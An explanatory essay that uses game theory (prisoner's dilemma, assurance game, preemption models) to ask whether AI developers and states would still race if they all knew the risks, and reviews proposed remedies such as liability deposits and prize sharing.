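# Would AI developers and states still race if they all knew the risk?

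## What is a collective action problem, and how could it survive shared knowledge of a danger?

In an AI race, companies or states develop artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as they can, putting speed ahead of the work that would make it safe. The alternative is restraint, which means pausing or developing slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Rivals may race because they do not know, or do not believe, how dangerous it is. If that were the only reason, the race would end once everyone had accurate beliefs about the danger. But social scientists also explain outcomes that nobody wants as collective action problems, which can arise even when nobody is mistaken about the danger.

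Two developers, A and B, might be roughly equal in strength and both accept that a race could end in a catastrophe that would harm them both. Both would prefer joint restraint, in which neither races, to a race. But before A slows down, it has to consider what would happen to it if B kept racing, and what it would give up by slowing down if B was going to slow down anyway. The size of the danger is relevant to both questions, but A can't answer either from that alone.

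In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of the Battle of Delium, which Socrates recalls in two of Plato's dialogues, though reading the problem into Plato is probably anachronistic. A soldier in the line reasons that if the defence is going to hold, his own presence will hardly matter, and he risks death for nothing by staying. If the line is going to break, staying is more dangerous and just as pointless. He does better to run either way. His comrades can reason the same way, so the army flees before the enemy has moved, even though all the soldiers may be brave and each would have preferred that everyone stand and fight. Foreseeing the problem does not help, because a soldier who realises that the others are about to run has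 more reason to run first. Armies traditionally dealt with this by executing deserters, which made running more dangerous without telling soldiers anything new about the danger of a rout.

### Four payoffs and the games they make

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one actor, counting everything that actor cares about, such as profit, prestige, national security and survival. An actor's best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what it expects the others to do. A choice is dominant if it is the best response to anything the others might do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice, and it can be bad for everyone.

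A and B can each race or hold back, so there are four possible outcomes: both hold back, only A races, both race, or only B races. How A ranks these outcomes determines which game it is playing. The comparisons that matter most are whether A does better by racing or holding back if B holds back, and which is better for A if B races. The matrices below use the same four numbers throughout, with A's payoff first in each cell and B's second.

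In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone ranks highest, then joint restraint, then a joint race, and restraint alone comes last.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B: restraint | B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| A: restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A: racing | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is therefore dominant for A, and by the same arithmetic for B, so both race and each gets 2 when each could have had 3. This is the only equilibrium. The game is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept quiet. It is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it around 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s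 Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so A can conclude that it should race without knowing anything about B.

If the top two payoffs switch places, so that each developer gains more from joint restraint than from racing alone, the result is an assurance game.

| Assurance game | B: restraint | B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| A: restraint | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
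| A: racing | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Its other name, the stag hunt, comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both keep at it, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. In the same way, each AI developer does best by matching what the other does, whether that is restraint or racing. Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both equilibria, and both developers prefer joint restraint.

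They may still fail to reach mutual restraint. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is A's better choice only if p is above two thirds, a threshold we can call the required trust. If A has no idea what B will do and so sets p at one half, it races. Restraint is harder with more rivals. If a single racer is enough to spoil the outcome, A needs two-thirds confidence that all of its rivals will hold back. If four rivals each hold back with 90 percent probability, independently of one another, the chance that all four do so is just under 66 percent, which is not quite enough.

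Swapping the bottom two payoffs of the assurance game as well makes a joint race the worst outcome, worse than not racing while the rival does.

| Restraint dominant | B: restraint | B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| A: restraint | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A: racing | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Restraint is now best for each side whatever the other does. Joint restraint is the only equilibrium and requires no trust, so there is no collective action problem. The payoffs would look like this if a second racer added so much to the danger that even a developer left far behind would rather stay behind than join in. Anyone who expects knowledge of the danger to stop an AI race without any agreement or monitoring is in effect assuming these payoffs. People who have modeled AI races disagree about which matrix comes closest to the real situation.

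### What everyone knows, and what everyone knows that everyone knows

"They all know the risk" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes two of them with the example of a class whose instructor will be late. If every student has heard about the delay privately, it is mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it, but each student may think she alone does. If one student then says so aloud, the delay becomes common knowledge. Everyone now knows about it, knows that the others know, knows that they know that, and so on.

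A public announcement can change what people do even when it states only what they all know, because each person learns that the others know it too. In one example, exactly two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces, realized that the cook meant her, and wiped her face at the first ring. Since the other didn't, each concludes that she must be messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Both already knew that somebody was messy, since each could see the other, but until the announcement neither knew that the other knew it.

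Actors have complete information about a game when each knows the options and payoffs of all the others. In the classroom example, suppose every student would like to go for coffee during the delay, but only if the rest come along, and everyone knows this about everyone else. The students then have common knowledge of the delay and complete information about the game. They may still all stay in their seats until the instructor arrives, because each is waiting for someone else to stand up.

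The students don't know what the others will do, and rival developers can be in the same position. An actor in a race can know exactly how large the danger is and what its rival believes about it without knowing whether the rival will race.

Part of the gap is between knowing a rival's beliefs and knowing its payoffs. If A learns that B also puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, A still doesn't know how much B minds a catastrophe compared with finishing second, which also affects B's payoffs. Suppose A and B do know each other's payoffs, so that they have complete information, and it is common knowledge that both are rational. How much can A then predict about what B will do?

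In the prisoner's dilemma, A can predict that its rival B will race, but this gives A no reason to hold back. Learning more about B would not make restraint the better choice either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that if one option is worse than another whatever a rival does, it stays worse however much one learns about what the rival will do.

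In the assurance game, A cannot predict what B will do. It is a theorem that rational players who commonly believe in one another's rationality will choose only options that survive the repeated deletion of dominated ones. An assurance game has no dominated options, so all four combinations survive, including the one in which A holds back and B races. A may race because it expects B to race, and it may expect this because it thinks B expects A to race. Both can reason this way without misjudging the danger, the payoffs or each other's rationality.

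The game of chicken, in which each player wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races, can end even worse. Suppose the payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for restraint alone and 0 for a joint race, the numbers that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for its own version of the game. If each player thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back, each does best by racing, and both get the outcome they rank last. Either would have held back had it known that the other would race, but players can have common knowledge of the payoffs and of everyone's rationality without knowing what the other will do.

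Knowing more about a rival can even start a race. Suppose A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the assurance game. B would prefer to hold back if A did, but B knows A's payoffs, works out that A will race, and so races too. If B had known less and thought A more likely to hold back, B might have held back.

All of this assumes that the developers choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and that neither choice influences the other. If B can see A's choice and A expects B to match it, restraint can be A's best option even with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Real developers choose repeatedly and can partly watch one another.

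### The framing for AI companies

In 2016, Armstrong and colleagues described how competing AI developers could push one another into a race to the bottom on safety. Drawing on that work, OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can turn responsible development into a collective action problem. They defined responsible development as work on safety, security and social effects that keeps the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate. Such work takes money and, more importantly, time. When the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, a company that cuts its safety work can expect to move up the ranking. Its competitors can then expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. Once all have done so, the ranking is about the same as before, but every system is riskier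 than its own maker would have liked.

Drug companies also profit from being early to market, but the same thing does not happen with medicines. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products, which keeps safety above a minimum level. They judged these pressures weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily tell how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and in 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI.

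Their definition of a collective action problem covers more than the prisoner's dilemma. An older definition required that each actor gain by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Theirs requires only that each actor gain by not cooperating, given what it expects the others to do. This includes the assurance game whenever trust is too low, so it covers developers who would prefer to hold back and race only because they fear that others will.

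They also wrote out in general form the calculation that gave two thirds above. With p again standing for A's confidence in B's restraint, it is rational for A to hold back if

p × (joint restraint) + (1 − p) × (restraint alone) > p × (racing alone) + (1 − p) × (joint race),

where each bracket stands for A's payoff from that outcome. The formula has one probability and four payoffs, and from these Askell and colleagues derived five factors that favour cooperation.

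| Factor | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|
| High trust | It is more confident that its rivals will hold back |
| Shared upside | It expects more from joint restraint |
| Low exposure | It expects to lose less if it holds back and its rivals race |
| Low advantage | It expects to gain less by racing while its rivals hold back |
| Shared downside | It expects a joint race to turn out worse |

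The factors affect one another. When two front-runners are close, each has more to gain by racing while the other holds back. Each can see that the other is tempted to do the same, so they also trust each other less. If one company visibly comes to trust its rival more or less, the rival has reason to do the same.

The analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which does not exist in every market. It also mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which the three researchers did not believe. They left open whether an AI race would be a collective action problem at all.

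Askell and colleagues listed accurate beliefs as the first remedy. They wanted to correct the idea that safety risks can be ignored, the habit of looking only at who is ahead, and the belief that the companies' interests clash more than they do. They also thought common knowledge could help, because parties who do not realise that they share a concern may never begin to cooperate. They said that only in some cases are mistaken beliefs about the payoffs the source of the problem, so that correcting them solves it.

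Their formula helps to explain why the others are harder. News that racing is more dangerous than people thought lowers the expected payoff of a joint race, which is the shared downside on their list, and of racing alone. Both changes favour restraint. But if the catastrophe would strike everyone, the news also lowers the expected payoff of holding back while a rival races, since the developer that holds back may die in the rival's accident. This greater exposure favours racing. The net effect on the developer's choice depends on how far each payoff falls, and in particular on how much danger one more racer adds when another is already racing.

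## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

People who argue for racing often say they would gladly slow down if the other side did, but they usually go on to describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would race anyway. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) wrote out the payoffs behind this view in order to reject it, using the same 4, 3, 2 and 0 as the first matrix above. The prisoner's dilemma label is common. For example, *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

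Both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game have an equilibrium in which everyone races, so we need to know the rivals' payoffs, not just that they are racing, to tell which game they are in. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that although AI developers say they are racing and are plainly going fast, it doesn't follow that going fast is good for them, "even selfishly".

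### The racing gain and the shared loss

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, presents a model in which a single comparison determines whether two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Both countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work, and exactly one will get there first. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between restraint, which means developing at a baseline pace, and racing, which means moving faster by taking resources away from reducing risk. Both have the same information and judge the benefits and risks alike, so if they race, it is not because one of them is mistaken about the danger.

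The players are Country 1 and Country 2, and the letters A and B now stand for payoffs. The country that is first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country has a chance x of being first, where x is below one half. If at least one country races, both lose c, the expected harm from a catastrophe, no matter which is first.

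Suppose Country 2 holds back. Country 1 can then expect 0.5A + 0.5B from restraint, and (1 − x)A + xB − c from racing. Racing is better by

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

Racing raises the chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The gain from racing, g, is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B). Against a restrained rival, racing is the better choice if g is larger than c.

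If Country 2 races, Country 1 suffers c whether or not it races too, so racing is better by exactly g. As long as being first is worth more than being second, the best reply to racing is to race, however terrible the catastrophe would be. The size of the danger affects only the best reply to restraint, which is to race if g exceeds c (a prisoner's dilemma) and to hold back if c exceeds g (an assurance game).

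With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the racing gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A shared loss of 1 gives these payoffs, with Country 1's first:

| c = 1: prisoner's dilemma | Country 2: restraint | Country 2: racing |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: restraint | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| Country 1: racing | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

A shared loss of 2 gives these:

| c = 2: assurance game | Country 2: restraint | Country 2: racing |
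|---|---|---|
| Country 1: restraint | 6, 6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| Country 1: racing | 5.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |

A country that races alone gets 6.6 in the first game, more than the 6 it would get from joint restraint, but only 5.6 in the second. In both games, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 1.6 less than if it had raced too.

Suppose a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 20. Then c = 1 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and c = 2 to a 10 percent chance, and the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at 8 percent. If both countries had put the risk at 2 percent and now learn that it is 7 percent, they have much more to fear, but they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. If they learn instead that it is 9 percent, neither will want to race if the other holds back. But if they had put the risk at 10 percent and correctly learn that it is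 5 percent, they lose their reason to hold back and end up in a race that gives each of them 5, when joint restraint would have given each of them 6.

Restraint carries no risk of catastrophe in this model, so c represents only the danger that racing adds. A government that thought AGI was about equally dangerous with or without a race would have a small c, however frightened it was. The racing gain, g, can change too. If the country that came second received 6 instead of 2, g would fall to 0.8, and even a shared loss of 1 would make the game an assurance game. Sharing the benefits of AGI could therefore change the game in the same way as bad news about its risks.

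Other modelers have also found that the type of game depends on the danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding preemptive strikes and sudden "wonder weapons" to the model makes matters worse, while adding cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

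In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the players face a dilemma only when risk is counted. In each round, both players get 2 if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe, so without risk they do better by racing together, which game theorists call a deadlock. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risk does not lead to disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, both would have done better by being safe, even though being unsafe still gives a higher payoff in every round.

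### How likely would doom have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also criticized the prisoner's dilemma label. One of the arguments it disputed came from the writer Hunter Ash. Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, which makes deterrence possible, but that those who fear AGI think building it is the same as firing it. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds AGI and keeps it under control. Ash concluded that holding back makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

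In the post's model, both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gets W and the other gets −W. The builder loses control with probability q, in which case both sides get D, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − q|D|. This is above 0, the payoff if neither builds, only if q is below

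W / (W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this crossover and an assurance game above it. As in the RAND model, the comparison is between the gain from racing, (1 − q)W, and the shared loss, q|D|. But here a higher q also reduces the gain from racing, because the winner gains nothing if it loses control of the AI.

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50 percent, roughly Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, the crossover falls to 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 percent. The author considers nine a conservative figure, since doom would mean at least a complete loss of human control over the future. He notes that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, and argues that, on the AI companies' own views, an agreement with China should be possible. Whether it is depends on how the companies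 weigh the two outcomes as well as on the probabilities they assign. One commenter replied that someone who hoped superintelligence would save them from ageing and death might value winning far more highly.

The crossover formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, because a side whose rival has stopped has nobody to lose to. Fear of losing is then no reason to build, although it does increase the trust a side needs before it stops. In the RAND model, by contrast, restraint means going slower and someone still comes first, so a worse second place increases the gain from racing. A full halt would therefore remove a motive for cheating that an agreement to slow down leaves in place, provided that each side can be sure the other has halted.

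Both models also assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that further work could change. The LessWrong author similarly concedes in the comments that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, restraint might be the best choice whatever the rival did. For that to hold in the RAND model, a second racer would have to add more than g to each country's expected loss. With the numbers above and a loss of 20 from a catastrophe, that means another 8 percentage points of risk beyond the first racer's.

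### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

The LessWrong post leaves the probability of doom for readers to fill in. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone with a good reason to race must also accept that racing is very dangerous. It responds in part to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had argued that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. In a passage that the LessWrong post quotes, Aschenbrenner also argues against hoping for a treaty, because governments that took AI seriously enough to worry about safety would also see that military and economic predominance was at stake. In the RAND model's terms, learning how powerful AI will be raises g as well as c.

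Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. They argue that a racing state would still have to overcome three dangers.

The first is war, because a decisive advantage has to include the power to defeat nuclear deterrence, so rivals would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence. They could steal its results, which would wipe out the American lead. If security prevented theft, they might attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could escape this danger if its rivals had not realized what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but hiding something so large would be hard. Rivals might also choose not to attack if they thought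 their own chances of winning were good enough, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

The next risk is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but a system able to defeat every military would be an extreme threat if it escaped its makers' control. They also think only a very rapid jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. A rapid jump would leave little time to develop methods of control. Finally, a state could avoid both disasters and still lose what it was racing to protect, because the few people who controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too.

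They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races.

The argument is strongest against people who accept its premises. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence has less reason to fear a war over it, but also less reason to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who also warn of war and loss of control in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), cite the political scientist James Fearon as a doubter. He thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

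I would put more weight on a different premise about what states want. Katzke and Futerman say that any non-negligible chance of these disasters would make both states prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

This follows if states care only about survival and security, as the two assume. Such a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that has stopped, so even a small danger makes stopping too the better choice. A state that also wanted wealth or dominance would gain from racing, and the danger would have to exceed that gain, as in the other models.

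Even a state that cares only about survival may race if it doubts that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but in one of their examples the United States builds superintelligence despite estimating a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It does so because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, allow that it may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, though they think such certainty is implausible.

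### What if one side is ahead?

In the models so far the rivals are equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state be ahead. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes all
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, in multiples of the value of a safe win
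- technological uncertainty, which makes a lead count for less

Each state either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused, there is none. A "pause" in this model is a temporary halt for safety, after which somebody still wins. Four outcomes are possible:

| World | What the states do in equilibrium |
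|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |

When two equal states are in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), the game they face depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. By the paper's formulas, if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, they are in Preemption, which for equal states is the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in Trust, the assurance game. Above that, they are in Safe Harmony, where restraint is each state's best choice whatever the other does. Safe Harmony is possible here because a second racer adds some danger. If one state pauses while the other races, the pausing state still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely,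 so the overall risk of catastrophe is about 12 percent. If it races too, the risk rises to 15 percent.

Now keep the cost of catastrophe at 2 and let one state pull ahead. The beliefs of both states about the danger stay the same, but the game changes twice:

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose the same pace | Resulting world |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | Trust |
| 73 percent | Preemption |
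| 88 percent | Subversion |

In the middle case, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent by racing while the frontrunner pauses, and it considers that worth the risk. The frontrunner would rather both paused, but it can predict that the laggard will race, so it races too. With a bigger lead, the frontrunner still has a 62 percent chance of winning if it pauses and the laggard races, which is high enough for it to pause. The laggard still races, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Accurate beliefs that would make restraint possible between equals may therefore not be enough when one side is behind.

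Roussel and colleagues think the world may be getting closer to a moratorium that serves each state's own interest, because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence includes open letters from experts, polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This shows growing concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper, they acknowledge that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race, while China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

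With more than two rivals, restraint holds only if the danger outweighs the gain from racing for every rival able to race. In the RAND model, once one rival races, everyone bears the full shared loss, so the others do better by racing too. States are also not single actors. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, which can favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run.

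### What if the choice is not made only once?

The assurance game may be easier to solve when the countries don't choose simultaneously. Suppose Country 1 can hold back first, in a way that Country 2 can see and Country 1 cannot quickly undo. In the assurance game, where the shared loss is 2, Country 2 then gets 6 by holding back and 5.6 by racing, so it holds back. Country 1 can foresee this, so it has good reason to go first. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the shared loss is 1, Country 2 would get 6.6 by racing, and Country 1 would be left with 3.4. Going first would then be a mistake unless Country 1 could later penalize Country 2 for racing.

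Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on this kind of influence when they argue that a state can use cooperation or deterrence to affect whether its opponent races. Rivals who choose repeatedly have more ways to reward restraint. In RAND's repeated version of the game, the returns from AI during the race matter as well as the final prize. But restraint can also become less worthwhile over time. Roussel and colleagues expect pausing to make sense only until further safety work brings smaller gains than getting ahead of the rival.

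## Does the risk of losing everything make racing irrational for each developer?

A developer that dies in its own accident cannot benefit from being first, so racing can seem unjustifiable whatever the prize. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, adds that no developer knows in advance that it will win, and that even the winner may lose on balance if it deploys a system it cannot yet control. On that view, every developer in the race, even the current leader, may expect to end up worse off.

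The usual reply is that this argument compares racing with a world in which nobody races, and no developer can choose that world alone. If its rival will race anyway, a developer can only choose between a dangerous race it might win and one it will probably lose. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nobody would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding for an ordinary market, but states may build AGI on similar odds because everyone shares the risk and only the winner gets the prize.

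### How the cost of catastrophe cancels out

David Tan worked this argument out mathematically in a December 2025 paper, revised in May 2026. The paper models AGI deployment as a preemption game between two states, in which each chooses when to deploy and deploying first is worth more than deploying second.

The value of AGI, V, changes unpredictably over time. The chance that it is safe, π, rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the states learned at a rate of 0.2 a year, for instance, π would be 18 percent after one year and 63 percent after five. The state that deploys first pays an investment cost, I. If the AGI is safe, the first state gets V and the other gets nothing, at least when the winner takes all. If it is not safe, both lose D, the cost of a global catastrophe. At any given moment, a state can therefore expect

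- πV − (1 − π)D − I if it deploys first
- −(1 − π)D if it waits and its rival deploys.

The difference is πV − I. The catastrophe term appears in both lines and cancels, so going first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. Tan calls I/π the preemption threshold.

A state that considered only whether deployment was worth its risks would require a higher V. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, the survival threshold. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys.

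Suppose that I is 10, π is 80 percent and V is 25. (These numbers are illustrative and not Tan's.)

| Expected payoff to a state | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −10 | −30 |
| It waits and its rival deploys | −20 | −40 |
| Neither ever deploys | 0 | 0 |

Going first is better than going second by 10 in both columns. When D doubles, the preemption threshold stays at 12.5 while the survival threshold rises from 37.5 to 62.5, so the suicide region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. The larger D neither causes nor prevents any deployments, but it makes some that would have been worth the risk self-harming.

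States need not regard defeat as worse than catastrophe to race, though the Lowy Institute article suggests that this is why they do. In Tan's model, a state that thought extinction a thousand times worse than defeat would still go first, because waiting would leave it facing the same chance of extinction, and defeat as well.

Tan thinks the model explains why the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of existential risk. The speedup is weak evidence for the model, because governments that did not believe the warnings would have sped up too.

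### What if the rival might wait?

Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now at the same level of safety, so waiting does not reduce the danger. The last row of the table covers the case where the rival would wait too. A state that deploys against such a rival lowers its payoff from 0 to −10, or to −30 if the catastrophe is twice as bad. The two states are therefore in an assurance game in the suicide region, and a larger D increases the loss from breaking joint restraint.

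Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same point. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, because its rival fears retaliation. The threshold for a first strike then has the same formula as the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/π, except that π is now the chance that the strike disarms the rival. This threshold rises with D. Tan also accepts that an AGI leader would go back to weighing the catastrophe against the prize if it could verify that its rival was far behind.

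The same cancellation explains why racing was always the best reply to racing in Abraham and colleagues' game. With g at 1.6 and c at 200, a country whose rival races can expect −194 if it races and −195.6 if it holds back. But if its rival holds back, it can expect −192.4 if it races and 6 if it also holds back.

Tan's model is therefore compatible with models in which a large shared loss permits restraint. Tan assumes that a country's rival will go ahead, while in those models the rival may hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that a high enough danger can even rule out perpetual racing when firms can keep adjusting their pace to one another's.

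### Would a smaller disaster change the calculation?

Tan doubts the common expectation that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI such as a market crash or a power failure, would frighten rivals into cooperating. Even if the rivals conclude from the disaster that D is larger than they thought, D still cancels. Tan expects a warning shot to work only if it is bad enough to make governments change the payoffs.

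I and π are both fixed in this argument. Fixing π seems the weaker assumption, because people who live through an AI disaster may learn that failure is more likely, as well as that it would be worse. In the example, if both states lowered their estimate of π from 80 to 40 percent, the preemption threshold would double to 25, and neither would gain anything by going first. Winning is worth less when the winner is less likely to survive. So learning that catastrophe is more likely can deter a state from racing even when its rival is sure to race, whereas learning only that catastrophe would be worse cannot.

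Tan also considers states that differ in how safe they are, or think they are. The advantage of going first is then

πₒV − I + D(πₒ − πᵣ),

where πₒ is the chance that the state's own AGI is safe and πᵣ is the chance that its rival's is. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If a state puts its own chance at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, a catastrophe costing 100 adds 10 to the advantage of going first, and one costing 200 adds 20. The more such a state fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to deploy before its rival does. Tan hears this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

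Two rivals can both feel this pull only if at least one is wrong about who is safer. If both accepted the figures of 80 and 70 percent, the less safe state would find that going first added 10 to its expected loss from catastrophe. In the example, letting the safer state go first would leave it 2.5 better off. Accurate shared beliefs would therefore remove the less safe state's reason to hurry, but leave the safer state with a stronger one.

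### Liability and shared prizes

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work and proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is private liability, a penalty that falls only on the state or company that deploys, so it doesn't cancel out in the comparison between deploying and following. If the penalty is P and the winner still takes all, the preemption threshold rises to (I + (1 − π)P)/π.

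To find the right size for P, Tan asks when a planner who cared equally about both players would deploy. The planner counts the catastrophe once for each player, and so waits until V reaches (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. The preemption threshold matches the planner's when P is 2D. In the example with D at 100, a penalty of 200 would raise the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 62.5.

Nobody could collect the penalty after human extinction, so Tan proposes collecting it beforehand. Before deploying, the developer would place capital in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. But Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that a developer expecting total dominance might willingly forfeit whatever it had posted. Smaller deposits would still raise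 the threshold somewhat, and Tan thinks they suit disasters that people would survive. The proposal is also harder to apply to states, which are the players in the model, because no regulator has authority over the United States and China to hold the money.

The second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower is guaranteed a share S of V, the preemption threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)π), which grows without limit as S approaches one half. Two states that split the benefits equally have no reason to pay for being first. To match the planner's threshold, S has to be

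(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which comes to 40 percent in the example, and to 44 percent if D is 200. A worse catastrophe therefore calls for more sharing, but never for more than half.

The economist Li Gan also finds, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), that a smaller prize slows the race. In Gan's model, three AI companies compete for a prize that makes up half of what the industry stands to gain. They put half their computing power into making AI more capable and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Cutting the prize to a quarter lowers that research to about 8 percent of computing power and the risk to 49 percent. Sharing seems to me the more promising of Tan's remedies, because nobody has to post an impossibly large sum. But the follower has to believe that the winner will pay, even though it may be unable to force the winner to.

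### Total risk and added risk

Like the RAND model, Tan's leaves out any danger that a second racer adds. Once that danger is counted, the shared loss no longer cancels. Let c₁ be the shared loss with one racer and c₂ the shared loss with two. Against a rival that races, racing is better by

g − (c₂ − c₁).

If the rival holds back, racing is better than holding back by g − c₁. Racing is irrational for each country, whatever the other does, if the loss from the first racer's risk and the loss from the second racer's added risk are each greater than g.

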